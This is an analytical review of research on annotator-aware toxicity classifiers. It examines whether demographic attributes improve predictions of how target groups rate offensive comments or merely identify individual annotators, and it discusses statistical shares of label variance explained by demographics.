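| Individual ratings (MAE) | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The group's average rating (MAE) | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Variance within the group (MAE) | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| Ratings where the group's average was at least 1 (MAE) | 0.96 | 0.80 |

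All four errors fell by between 17% and 28%. The last row matters most for moderation because it covers the comments that target-group members found offensive.

However, the system helped other people at least as much. Across all annotators, the individual error fell from 0.88 to 0.69. The error for target-group members was 0.01 higher than the overall figure before and 0.04 higher after. Their comments may be harder to predict, but on these numbers the system improved predictions for them without closing the gap.

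The "group average" is also often just one person's rating. Black people made up about 16% of the annotators in the jury learning test, which used the same dataset. At that rate, only about 18% of comments with five annotators would have two or more Black annotators. When GPT-2 guesses the wrong group, the score measures how well the system predicts the ratings of people the comment didn't target.

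Fleisig and colleagues see the improvement in predicting variance as a sign that the system does not treat a group as a monolith. The improvement is real, but the error of 1.22 is larger than the median variance of ratings in the whole dataset, which is 0.8, so the system's predictions don't reliably show whether a target group is united or divided about a comment.

### Which groups the system predicted well

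Fleisig and colleagues also report errors by annotator group. Among the lowest were 0.37 for conservatives, 0.63 for non-binary annotators and 0.64 for Native Americans. The main text lists transgender annotators among the five groups with the highest errors, all above 1.24. In the appendix, however, the error for transgender annotators is 0.73, and only liberals have an error of 1.24.

The appendix figures don't fit the overall result well either. Weighting the errors for liberals, independents and conservatives by their shares of the annotator pool gives an average of about 0.87, well above the reported 0.69. The team may have calculated them on a different part of the data. Errors probably varied between groups, but these numbers are too inconsistent to show whether the system predicted transgender annotators' judgments poorly. There are also no text-only errors for the same groups, so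 it is unclear which group gained most from the system.

### Which information reduced the error

To find out what the rating model was using, Fleisig and colleagues trained versions with different information and tested them on all annotators:

| Information besides the text | Individual ratings (MAE) | Variance (MAE) | Average rating (MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| IDs | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.51 |
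| Demographics | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Demographics and IDs | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| All three | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Race and two survey questions | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.44 |

Demographics and survey answers each reduced the individual error by 0.09, and together they reduced it by 0.19. The two survey questions in the last row ask whether toxic posts are a problem and which kinds of sites the person uses. Combined with race, they worked as well as the full set of demographics, so a developer could ask far fewer intrusive questions. But this version still requires people's race, and it is much less accurate than the best one.

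The smaller differences may not mean much. When the team gave the model one attribute at a time, nine of the eleven versions did worse than text alone. With only gender, for example, the error was 1.0, which is 0.12 higher than with text alone. A model can learn to ignore a useless sentence, so adding gender shouldn't raise the error that much. Training seems to have been unstable enough to produce differences as large as the gain from demographics alone, and the team reports only one score per version.

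Adding annotator IDs made the predictions of Fleisig and colleagues' model worse, whereas in jury learning IDs lowered the error to 0.61. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model handles descriptive words well but makes little use of arbitrary codes. They put the ID in front of the text, while jury learning gave each annotator a learned embedding. Their explanation fits the rest of the comparison, since with similar demographics and no IDs their model had an error of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for jury learning.

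The way they assigned the IDs also supports this. The dataset had none, so they gave one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. An ID therefore adds no information to the full description. Including it still raised the error from 0.69 to 0.74, so the increase must come from how the information was presented or how the model was trained.

### Descriptions that single out one person

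Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator. The full description could therefore identify an individual annotator, and a language model may learn from it much more easily than from a numeric ID. The model could then learn how one particular religious parent rates comments instead of how religious parents tend to rate them.

It had the opportunity to do so. Kumar and colleagues gave each block of 20 comments to five people. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment and used 97,620 of the 107,620 comments for training. Unless they happened to keep the blocks together, the test annotators also appeared in the training data, which included about 18 of their 20 comments on average.

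Some of the gain from combining demographics with survey answers may therefore come from recognizing individuals. The two kinds of information could also complement each other, and the scores fit both explanations. A shuffled control, which gives each person someone else's description throughout, would help distinguish the two explanations. Sorensen and colleagues' results for unseen annotators from the same dataset are not encouraging, since demographics helped only slightly and the improvement was generally not significant.

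Fleisig and colleagues wanted to avoid tracking individuals with IDs, but a description that fits only one person in the dataset compromises that person's privacy nearly as much as an ID would.

### Survey answers in place of demographics

If survey answers provide most of the useful information, developers could leave out questions about race or sexuality. Jaggi and colleagues tested this on the same dataset. With survey answers alone, their four models had errors between 0.70 and 0.75. Each model's error was 0.01 to 0.04 lower than with demographics alone.

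Adding demographics to the survey answers lowered the error by another 0.02 in three models and by 0.06 in the network with the large embedding, much less than the 0.10 that Fleisig and colleagues found. The two prompted models, which were not trained on the annotators' ratings and so could not have memorized anyone's description, improved by only 0.02. This fits the suspicion that Fleisig and colleagues' model partly relied on identifying individuals, though a trained model can also learn real group patterns that a prompted one lacks.

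Jaggi and colleagues guessed annotators' demographics from other answers. The guesses worked nearly as well as the real demographics, with errors 0.01 to 0.02 higher in three models and 0.05 higher in the fourth. Yet the guesses were poor. They were right about gender 63% of the time and about LGBT status 38% of the time, although guessing "not LGBT" for everyone would have been right 81% of the time. They were right about race 47% of the time. The team compares this with a baseline of 9%, but always guessing "White" should have done better than the model, since 71% of the annotators in the dataset were White.

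If mostly unreliable guesses at the attributes work nearly as well as the true ones, the true ones can't be adding much. Jaggi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, but they also warn that innocuous survey questions can reveal demographics. Judging by these accuracies, that risk was modest here. The researchers measured errors only across the whole pool, so survey answers might still be a worse substitute for demographics when predicting how target-group members judge comments about their own group.

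It is also unclear which survey answers matter. When Fleisig and colleagues tested the answers one at a time, the most useful was whether a person considers toxic posts a problem, but adding it to the text only reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.87. In their own analysis, Kumar and colleagues found that people who thought toxic content was very frequently a problem had only 1.125 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, compared with those who thought it was not a problem. The labeling itself may have partly shaped some other answers. Annotators reported whether they had seen or been targets of toxic content only after rating their twenty comments, which could have affected what they remembered.

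In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalyzed three subsets of the same data with a statistical model that allows for differences between individual annotators and between comments. Only two characteristics had a clear effect of their own in all three subsets: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the particular comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. Demographics and general attitudes did not, though the method deliberately shrinks small effects toward zero, and the two answers about the comment may account for variation that other characteristics would otherwise explain. Those two answers are no use for prediction, because anyone who can ask a person whether a new comment should be removed can also ask whether it is toxic.

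The results for attitudes were somewhat better on D3CODE. Maurer and colleagues split its annotators into two random halves, and caring about protecting vulnerable people had an effect in both. They also found signs that women rate texts with slurs related to prostitution as more toxic. A target-group model needs patterns like this, which connect who the annotator is with what the text says and which a survey about general attitudes could easily miss.

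### Speaking for a group instead of asking it

Even an accurate system is open to an ethical objection, because a company could use its predictions of what Black or transgender people would say as a reason not to hire or consult them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, and calls such representation "technocratic ventriloquism". A prediction gives people no chance to explain themselves, reject the question or hold anyone to account.

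Fleisig and colleagues largely agree. They write that modeling is no substitute for adequate representation of minoritized groups in data collection, and that it risks imputing a single opinion to a group. They argue that the system should direct attention to the right people, for example by identifying comments on which a platform should collect more ratings from a community, or by passing the decision to its members.

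*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) takes a similar position on language models that estimate group opinions. It recommends combining them with regular human audits and accepts that high-stakes decisions can require direct participation no matter how good the estimates are.

I think this reply works only if the system can find the comments on which a target group disagrees with the majority. Fleisig and colleagues don't report how many of those it would catch. They report an error of 0.80 on comments that the target group found offensive, on a scale where one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". A system with errors that large would probably miss many of the comments on which the group disagrees, and a platform that consults people only when the system prompts it to won't ask anyone about the comments the system misses.

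*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) proposes stricter conditions when simulations of marginalized groups play a significant role in policy. Developers should check the simulations against experiences that the communities report, involve those communities in collecting the data, and disclose which differences within a group the model can't capture. Fleisig and colleagues did compare their predictions with ratings from real members of the target groups, and they tried to measure disagreement within groups. But the ratings came from crowdworkers who were paid a dollar per completed task and had no part in designing it. The comments date from December 2019 to August 2020, and a platform that relied on the predictions without collecting new ratings couldn't tell when people's views had changed.

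## Testing whether demographic labels add information or only identify the annotator

If annotators' attributes improve a model's predictions, the model may have learned how a group judges texts, or it may only have identified individual annotators. The model built by Fleisig and colleagues may have done the latter.

Two experiments led by Matthias Orlikowski of Bielefeld University try to determine whether demographic labels add information or only identify the annotator. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues randomly reassigned annotators to groups and checked whether the predictions got worse. In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model on annotators' attributes, then looked at whose judgments it predicted better and whether the improvement carried over to annotators absent from its training data.

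### Group averages and individual people

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what is true of an individual from what is true of a group. The textbook chapter *Appendix F* gives the example of concluding that Sally likes Star Wars because most people do. Similarly, White annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but it doesn't follow that a particular White annotator will.

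A group difference can still improve prediction, though often by less than one might expect. Suppose half the annotators are women and half are men, and 60% of the women and 45% of the men would call a joke about women drivers toxic. A text-only model is most accurate if it predicts "toxic" for everybody, which is right 52.5% of the time. A model that also receives the annotator's gender can predict "toxic" for women and "not toxic" for men, which is right 57.5% of the time but still wrong for 40% of the women.

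Now suppose the joke is milder, and 40% of women but only 25% of men object. Both models do best by predicting "not toxic" for everybody, so the annotator's gender doesn't change any prediction, even though women are 1.6 times as likely to object.

Real group differences can be even smaller. In Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness data, the gap between Black and Asian annotators is 0.18 points. We would see about the same gap if Black annotators rated one comment in six a point higher and the two groups agreed on the rest. A model would have to identify those comments to gain much from the difference.

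### A layer for each demographic group

In their 2023 experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues started from Davani and colleagues' model, which has one output layer per annotator. They used the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues, drawing comments at random until they had more than 5,000 annotators, then adding every other label those people had given. The resulting dataset had 111,780 labels by 5,002 annotators on 22,360 comments. They counted ratings of 2 to 4 as toxic and ratings of 0 and 1 as not toxic.

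Thousands of output layers were manageable to train. Each adds only 1,538 weights to a text model that has 125 million, and a round of training and testing took about three and a half hours on one graphics card. The number of labels was a tighter limit than computing power, since each person had given 22 labels on average, and about 17 of those were used for training.

The team compared three versions of the model:

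1. The baseline has only the annotators' own output layers, on top of RoBERTa.
2. In the demographic version, the list of numbers that RoBERTa produces for a comment first passes through a layer that the annotator shares with everyone in the same group, for example all women or everyone aged 25 to 34.
3. In the shuffled control, the group layers are still there, but the team assigned annotators to them at random while keeping the group sizes the same.

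If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers for comment $x$, $G_g$ the layer for group $g$, and $W_j$ the layer for annotator $j$, who belongs to group $g(j)$, the demographic version computes its scores for "toxic" and "not toxic" (leaving out constant terms) as

$$s_j(x) = W_j\, G_{g(j)}\, h(x)$$

The shuffled control replaces $g(j)$ with a random group. Some annotators keep their true group by chance, but each shuffled group has roughly the same mix of people as the whole pool, so membership carries no information about an annotator.

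The shuffled control matters because a group layer adds 590,592 weights, and a bigger model may do better for reasons unrelated to demographics. If the real groups help, the model that uses them should beat both the shuffled version and the baseline.

The formula applies two linear steps in a row, which are equivalent to one, so in principle $W_j$ alone could learn anything that $W_j$ and $G_{g(j)}$ can learn together (assuming nothing non-linear sits between them, as the team's description suggests). The group layer can only make learning easier, by letting the model use labels from others in the same group when an annotator has few of their own. These annotators had 17 training labels each, so this sharing could have helped a lot.

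### Real groups did no better than random ones

The team repeated four-fold cross-validation three times, for 12 rounds of training and testing, and calculated macro-F1 separately for each group of annotators. The table shows the average and standard deviation over the 12 rounds for the three gender groups and three others. Always predicting the more common label would give a macro-F1 between 40 and 45 for these groups.

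| Annotators | Number | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,116 | 68.00 ± 0.49 | 67.66 ± 0.46 | 67.63 ± 0.53 |
| Women | 2,450 | 62.23 ± 0.53 | 62.25 ± 1.19 | 62.41 ± 0.92 |
| Non-binary | 23 | 56.33 ± 6.00 | 56.80 ± 7.24 | 58.00 ± 7.49 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 489 | 59.39 ± 1.58 | 60.44 ± 1.05 | 60.52 ± 1.37 |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.34 ± 2.07 | 64.70 ± 2.21 | 62.77 ± 2.39 |
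| Below high school | 25 | 58.28 ± 4.68 | 62.12 ± 4.90 | 60.17 ± 4.25 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the groups read different comments. For the youngest annotators, grouping people by age raised the score by about a point over the baseline, and grouping them at random raised it by slightly more. Without the random control, the gain from grouping by age could be mistaken for a small demographic effect.

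The three versions score within half a point of each other for both men and women, and the groups are large enough to make this result credible. Gender added almost no information beyond what this model already had.

The result for the 134 gay and lesbian annotators is harder to interpret. With real groups, the model scored 66.11 ± 2.20, which the team describes as several points better than the baseline, though they say the large variance offsets the gain. The model's performance with real groups did not differ significantly from the shuffled control in any of the 12 rounds.

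Across all groups, Orlikowski and colleagues report no significant difference between real groups and either alternative. In their appendix, however, real and shuffled groups differed significantly for bisexual annotators in six of the 12 rounds, and two of these differences remained significant after correction for repeated testing. Two also remained significant for women. The counts don't show whether the real or shuffled groups performed better, and two rounds out of 12 is not a reliable effect, but a larger study of sexual minorities would be worth running.

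### Twenty-three non-binary annotators

The experiment included too few non-binary annotators to show whether group information helps predict how they label. There were 23, with about 115 labels in each test round. If a model gets roughly two thirds of labels right, a score based on 115 labels will typically be off by four or five points by chance. The spread of six to seven points in the table is about what one would expect from chance alone.

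Averaging over 12 rounds helps less than it seems to, because the team reused the same 460 or so labels three times. The test could easily miss a real gain of three points, which is larger than any difference for men or women.

The model also had little data from which to learn about non-binary annotators, since each round left about 345 labels to train the 590,592 weights of the non-binary layer. Even a precise measurement of no gain would mainly have shown that this design can't learn from so few people. Finding no significant difference is evidence against a useful effect for the 2,450 women, but it is almost no evidence against one for the 23 non-binary annotators.

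### What the shuffled control settles

In their work on jury learning, Gordon and colleagues never tested annotator IDs without group attributes. The 2023 experiment makes that comparison on data from the same source. Its results suggest that group attributes add little for large groups once the model has a separate layer for each annotator.

The models Orlikowski and colleagues tested always had the annotator's own labels as well as the attributes, so the result doesn't show that attributes are useless to a model with no other information about the annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can serve as a starting guess about someone.

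The comparison also lacked a text-only model, so we can't tell how much the individual layers had learned from 17 labels each. If they had learned very little, the attributes weren't redundant, and the group layers failed to pick up a pattern that another design might have found. The team mentions embeddings and written descriptions as alternatives, and used written descriptions in its next experiment.

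### Attributes, IDs or both in a language model

For the 2025 experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues combined five datasets containing 147,648 labels from 2,614 annotators. Only the offensiveness and safety tasks concern harm. The table's last two columns show how much the model could learn about each seen annotator and how many unseen annotators the team tested it on.

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Labels | Training labels per seen annotator | Unseen annotators in the test |
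|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 35 | 53 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,400 | 244 | 25 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 35 | 102 |
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 34 | 53 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 29 | 297 |

The team trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the rating a given annotator gave to a given text. They trained it separately on four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the annotator's race, age, gender and education, the text with the annotator's ID number, and the text with both the attributes and the ID. They ran each version with 30 different random seeds because they were looking for small differences.

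### Annotators the model had seen

When the test used new texts but annotators seen in training, demographic attributes improved macro-F1 a little on all five tasks, and annotator IDs improved it far more. Adding attributes to the ID made no substantial difference, so the ID already covered whatever the attributes had contributed. The scores appear only in charts that don't list the numbers.

Fleisig and colleagues found the reverse ranking and attributed it to the use of arbitrary codes as IDs. But Llama 3 also received its IDs as plain text, in the form "unique identifier 72", and learned a lot from them. The explanation may hold for the smaller RoBERTa, but it isn't true of language models in general.

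The offensiveness task shows one way that an ID can help. Most of its labels fall in one category, and a model trained on the text alone mostly learned to predict that category, which macro-F1 penalizes heavily. If a few annotators often call comments "very offensive", a model that can identify them can learn to predict the rarer ratings.

Part of the gain on the safety task may come from careless annotators. The team reports using the 104 people who passed the quality checks in DICES-350, but its tables of training and test data show 123, the number before those checks. If someone clicks "safe" every time, a model can predict their labels very easily from their ID, even though they are hard to predict from the text. If the 19 people who failed the checks were in the data, the safety result overstates how much IDs help predict sincere differences of judgment.

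### Annotators the model had not seen

The team then divided the data by annotator. For offensiveness, the model was trained on 183 people and tested on 53 others. For safety, it was trained on 86 and tested on 25 others. The same texts could appear in training and testing, so even the text-only version had often learned how other people judged a text it was tested on. The attributes then had only to explain how a test annotator differed from those people.

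Adding attributes, IDs or both to the text barely improved predictions on any of the five tasks. This is unsurprising for IDs, since the model had not seen these annotators in training, but it is a problem for attributes. If the model had learned from the training data how older women or Black men tend to rate comments, it should have predicted the ratings of new annotators from those groups at least slightly better.

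This agrees with Sorensen and colleagues' weak results for demographics on unseen annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work that found learned annotator embeddings also fail to beat a text-only model on unseen annotators.

The harm-related tests are small, however. If the split for the safety task mirrored the pool, five or six of the 25 unseen annotators were Black. The team ran each version 30 times, but its tables describe a single split for each task, so the runs appear to have varied the training and kept the same people in the test. If so, the narrow confidence intervals show how stable the training is, and a different set of 25 people might still give a different result. The averages also cover everyone in the test, so a benefit to a few minority annotators would barely change them.

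### Who gained from the attributes

Attributes helped with seen annotators but not with unseen ones, and the team's explanation is that the model used a combination of attributes as a substitute for an ID. Suppose only one annotator in the offensiveness data is a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. Every training example with that description comes from him, so the description identifies him just as "unique identifier 72" would. A description that fits 17 people can't identify any one of them, so it helps only if those 17 people give similar ratings.

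Orlikowski and colleagues tested this prediction on two sets of seen annotators in each dataset: those with a unique combination of race, age, gender and education, and those with the most common combinations. The second set covered the five most common combinations for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, the top three for safety, and only the most common one for sentiment. For each set, they compared the model trained on attributes with the one trained on text alone.

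The largest gains were for annotators with unique combinations of demographic labels, with no consistent or substantial gain for those with common combinations. If the model had learned how groups rate, common combinations should have been easier, because each gave the model several people to learn from.

Orlikowski and colleagues consider another explanation, that people with rare combinations of attributes may have had more distinctive experiences, which shape their judgments more strongly. The test on unseen annotators can't fully rule this out. If only one annotator has a combination, that annotator is in either the training data or the test data, so the test can't show whether the combination predicts another person's judgments. The team thinks it more likely that the attributes identify the annotator, because annotator IDs improved the predictions so much.

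That argument isn't conclusive, since IDs would help under either explanation. The results on unseen annotators are better evidence. A young, Black, non-binary annotator may be the only one with that combination of attributes, but shares each attribute with someone else in the data. If any of these attributes strongly affected ratings, some of what the model learned should have carried over to new annotators.

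A more direct test would shuffle full demographic descriptions among annotators. A unique description would still single out one annotator but would no longer be true of them, so if the gain remained, the model must have been identifying people. Neither experiment ran this test, because the 2023 experiment used a shuffled control with only one attribute at a time and the 2025 experiment tested combinations without a shuffled control.

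### Why this affects minorities most

Unique combinations of demographic attributes are more common in some groups than in others. For each dataset, Orlikowski and colleagues list the ten most common combinations and ten randomly chosen unique ones. In four of the five datasets, all ten of the most common combinations belong to White men and women. Of the 50 sampled unique combinations, 45 belong to someone who is non-binary or not White. The five most common combinations in the offensiveness data cover 48 people, all White and aged 50 to 69.

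A model can most easily identify annotators from their attributes when they belong to a demographic minority, meaning a group that is small in the annotator pool. Suppose a developer adds demographics to a toxicity classifier and its predictions improve most for Black and non-binary annotators. Supporters of annotator-aware models hope for this result, but it would also appear if the model had memorized the habits of a few individuals and learned nothing about Black or non-binary people in general. Such memorization might be one reason Zhang and Çöltekin's model did so well on non-binary annotators.

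If demographic labels improve a model only by identifying the annotator, the improvement is still real for a developer who wants to predict how those annotators would judge new texts. An annotator ID would provide it more reliably, though, and without asking anyone about their race or gender. The improvement may disappear if the developer wants to represent minority users who labeled none of the data.

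Demographic labels that identify a single annotator could even do harm. If the only non-binary annotator aged 18 to 24 with a high school education is unusually tolerant of insults, the model learns from that person's 35 ratings to associate the description with low offensiveness. It may then predict low offensiveness ratings for everyone else who fits the description. The average results on unseen annotators show no sign of this harm, but an effect on so few people would barely change the average.

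The safety data offer the fairest comparison because Aroyo and colleagues balanced the annotator pool by race. The common combinations of attributes include millennial Asian men with college degrees and, depending on how the team broke a tie, young Black women without degrees. Adding attributes brought no substantial gain for annotators with common combinations in this dataset either. But each combination covers only five or six people, and the team reports a single score for all the common combinations together. No experiment has yet shown what a model could learn from a larger group, such as 200 Black women who all judged the same texts.

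### Predicting the spread of ratings on contested texts

A model might predict few individual ratings correctly and still reflect how divided people are about a text. To test this, Orlikowski and colleagues split the texts in each task at the median level of disagreement and compared the predicted spread of ratings with the actual spread.

They measured the difference as Wasserstein distance, the average distance ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose four annotators rate a comment 1, 1, 5 and 5. If a model predicts 1 for all of them, two ratings have to move four points each, so the distance is 8/4 = 2. If it predicts 1, 1, 1 and 5, only one rating has to move four points, so the distance is 4/4 = 1.

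On contested texts, attributes brought the predicted distributions closer to the actual ones, and IDs brought them closer still. With IDs, the model did almost as well on contested texts as on texts where people mostly agreed. The exception was offensiveness, one of the two tasks about harm, where contested texts remained clearly harder even with IDs. On texts where people mostly agreed, the kind of information made much less difference.

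An annotator-aware model's predictions reflect disagreement that majority vote discards, as long as the people who disagree are among the annotators it trained on.

However, part of the improvement is automatic. A text-only model predicts the same rating for every annotator, so if the team counted predicted ratings rather than the probabilities behind them, the model will do badly whenever people disagree. Any model whose predictions vary between annotators has an advantage. The distance also doesn't depend on who gave which rating. In the example, a model that predicts 5 for the two people who chose 1, and 1 for the two who chose 5, has a distance of zero. The distances alone therefore don't show whether the model attributed dissent to the right people, though the higher macro-F1 with IDs suggests that it often did.

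### How far the results reach

Both experiments used only annotators from the United States. The 2023 experiment covered gender, age, education and sexual orientation but not race, and the 2025 experiment covered race but not sexual orientation. So neither ran a shuffled control on race, and neither tested whether sexual orientation helps predict unseen annotators' judgments. Neither covered religion or political views, although Kumar and colleagues found larger differences by the importance of religion than by race.

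The choice of texts may matter more. Most of the texts were not selected because they attack a particular group, and the team did not match texts to annotators. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues expected group layers to help more on data that often refer to the groups being modelled. Race might make little difference to how people rate insults in general but a large difference to how they rate racist insults. Such an effect could disappear when ratings are averaged over all comments. It would matter most for members of the targeted groups, and these experiments provide little evidence about them.

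The 2023 team may also have hidden some disagreement when it simplified the ratings. It counted "slightly toxic" as not toxic, which removed any disagreement between a person who saw mild toxicity and one who saw none. Zhang and Çöltekin, who used data from the same source, set a lower threshold and counted any rating above zero as toxic.

The results also seem to hold for Mistral 7B, a language model of similar size. The team repeated the tests on seen annotators for intimacy and offensiveness, using ten runs per version. The scores were less stable, but attributes again helped a little and IDs helped much more. The team also tried Qwen2.5 but couldn't get stable results.

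Zhang and Çöltekin make the most direct challenge so far, arguing that earlier researchers found little because they looked at one attribute at a time. This is a fair criticism of the 2023 experiment, and Orlikowski and colleagues raised it themselves. It doesn't apply to the 2025 experiment, in which the model received all four attributes together.

Zhang and Çöltekin use eight attributes for the toxicity data, adding political ideology, sexuality, income and the importance of religion to the four in the 2025 experiment. The additional attributes might capture differences that race, age, gender and education miss, but they also make it more likely that a combination of attributes belongs to only one annotator. Comparing results for unique and common combinations, or testing only on annotators not seen in training, would show how much of the gain comes from demographic differences and how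 much from identifying individual annotators.

It is also unclear whether the models failed to learn demographic patterns or had little to learn. Orlikowski and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 could have learned stronger patterns had there been any, but that annotators' demographics have only a small effect on most ratings in these datasets.

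## How little label variation demographics explain, and why averaging makes it visible

Other teams have measured what share of the variation in labels is associated with annotators' demographics. The shares are small, but they depend on which total the researchers divide by, and a share can be small even when a small group's labels differ greatly from everyone else's.

### The measured shares

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined within-item variation, the differences among the labels that annotators give to the same text. They treated each label as "offensive" or "not offensive" and tested one demographic attribute at a time. No attribute explained more than 6.2% of this variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN's offensiveness data and 1.7% in DICES. Between 63% and 71% of annotator pairs agreed, depending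 on the dataset, and sharing a demographic group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) instead measured shares of the total variance, which includes differences between texts. For each of ten sets of labels, they fitted a regression that gives every text its own starting level and adds a fixed amount for each of the annotator's attributes. The attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variance. For comparison, attributes and attitudes together explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

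The table shows the five collections about harm. The last column, calculated from the other two percentages, is the attributes' share divided by everything the text leaves unexplained.

| Labels | Information about annotators | Attributes, share of total | Text, share of total | Attributes, share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | Demographics, attitudes, behavior | 10.6% | 24.3% | 14% |
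| Toxicity of 626 tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 56.6% | 10% |
| Social Bias Frames | Demographics | 3.1% | 72.7% | 11% |
| Offensiveness, POPQUORN | Demographics | 2.9% | 29.0% | 4% |
| Toxicity of 299 tweets, volunteers from 87 countries | Demographics | 1.7% | 41.5% | 3% |

Demographics explain similar shares of total label variance in Social Bias Frames and POPQUORN, at 3.1% and 2.9%. But texts in Social Bias Frames differ much more from one another, which makes its total variance larger. Of the variation that remains once the text is known, demographics explain about 11% in Social Bias Frames and 4% in POPQUORN. Adding some obviously harmless texts to a dataset could shrink the demographic share of total variance even if all existing labels stayed the same.

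Hu and Collier's 2.9% for POPQUORN can't be compared directly with the 2.6% that Wang and colleagues found in the same data, because the denominators and the rest of the method differ. Hu and Collier used all the attributes together and the full five-point scale.

### How much of the share is chance

Some of the 2.9% is probably chance, because POPQUORN's 13,036 offensiveness ratings come from only 262 people. If some of the few Hispanic annotators happen to be very lenient, a regression that ignores who gave each rating will attribute their leniency to their ethnicity.

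Maurer and colleagues checked this by repeating Pei and Jurgens's analysis with a separate starting level for each annotator. The estimated group differences barely changed, but their standard errors grew. The standard error of the 0.18-point gap between Black and Asian annotators rose from 0.04 to 0.16. None of the group differences remained statistically significant. The differences may still be real, but 262 people are too few to establish them.

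With about 50 ratings per person, the increase in standard errors also suggests that roughly a quarter of the variation the text doesn't explain comes from how strict each annotator is overall. With 16 demographic coefficients and 262 people, the regression would explain about 6% of the differences in strictness by chance, even if demographics had no effect. That is about 1% of total variance, or a third of Hu and Collier's figure. Wang and colleagues corrected their shares for bias, which should remove most of this inflation.

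### An 8% that does not measure demographics

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* that annotators' demographics account for about 8% of the variance in sexism labels. Their data were English and Spanish tweets, each labeled by six people. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each tweet and each annotator a separate baseline.

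The 8% is what remains after they attribute 92.3% of the variance to the tweets. Their own variance estimates show where the 92.3% comes from. The estimates are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language. Models of this type for yes-or-no labels also have a fixed error variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. Putting these together gives

$$\frac{33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30}{33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29} = 0.923$$

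The 92.3% therefore includes differences between annotators as well as between tweets, and the remaining 8% is the fixed error term. The calculation leaves out the demographic effects, so the study doesn't measure how much of the variation they explain.

In the model's estimates, differences in annotators' overall strictness make up nearly two thirds of the variance that tweets and language don't explain, even after accounting for demographics. Some demographic effects also look large. For example, with other attributes held constant, the odds that an annotator living in Africa called a tweet sexist were 0.06 times the odds for an annotator living in Europe.

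A person's own past ratings therefore predict much of the variation that demographics leave unexplained. Even the few clusters that Sorensen and colleagues formed from past ratings predicted new ratings better than the best demographic attribute with a similar number of groups.

### A small share and a large gap

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of annotators. Of these, 55% call a certain text offensive, compared with 40% of everyone else. If $p$ is the minority's share of the annotators, $d$ the gap between the two groups and $q$ the overall proportion who call the text offensive, then group membership explains this share of the variance:

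$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{q(1-q)} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.15^2}{0.415 \times 0.585} \approx 0.8\%$$

By the standards of the studies above, 0.8% is a very small share. But a model given each annotator's group can predict "offensive" for the minority. Without that information, it does best by predicting "not offensive" for everybody.

| Annotators | Accuracy without group | Accuracy with group |
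|---|---|---|
| Minority | 45% | 55% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 60% |
| All | 58.5% | 59.5% |

Pooled accuracy rises by one point, which a noisy experiment could easily miss, but accuracy for the minority rises by ten points. The model's predictions now match what most of the minority think.

The explained share is small partly because the group is small. If the two groups were the same size, the same 15-point gap would explain 2.3% of the variance. For a 10% minority to explain 6.2%, the maximum in D3CODE, 81% of its members would have to call the text offensive, compared with 40% of everyone else. Even the 1.7% maximum in DICES allows a gap of about 21 points between a tenth of the annotators and the rest. A small explained share therefore doesn't show that a minority's view is unimportant or close to the majority's.

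It doesn't show that a large gap exists either. A gap of the same size doesn't improve accuracy if most people in both groups would give the same label, as with the milder joke about women drivers.

### Differences that cancel across texts

Hu and Collier's regression adds the same amount for an attribute on every text, so it misses differences that go in opposite directions on different texts, like those between Goyal and colleagues' pools of annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* demonstrates this with simulated data in which men and women disagree in opposite directions on two comments, so pooling the comments completely hides the role of gender.

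That study therefore measured polarization separately for each comment before averaging, and found links to gender as well as ethnicity. In the toxicity data, the strongest link was for transgender annotators, but it rests on 31 observations. The published formula and its explanation have opposite signs, so it is unclear whether these groups disagree with other people or among themselves. The study also estimates that about 20 annotators per text are enough to measure such patterns reliably. D3CODE and DICES reach that number, but most datasets have far fewer.

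Maurer and colleagues found rating differences that depend on the text or on a second attribute. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the offensiveness ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, older annotators gave higher ratings than younger ones among liberals but lower ratings among conservatives. An average for each age group would hide most of these differences.

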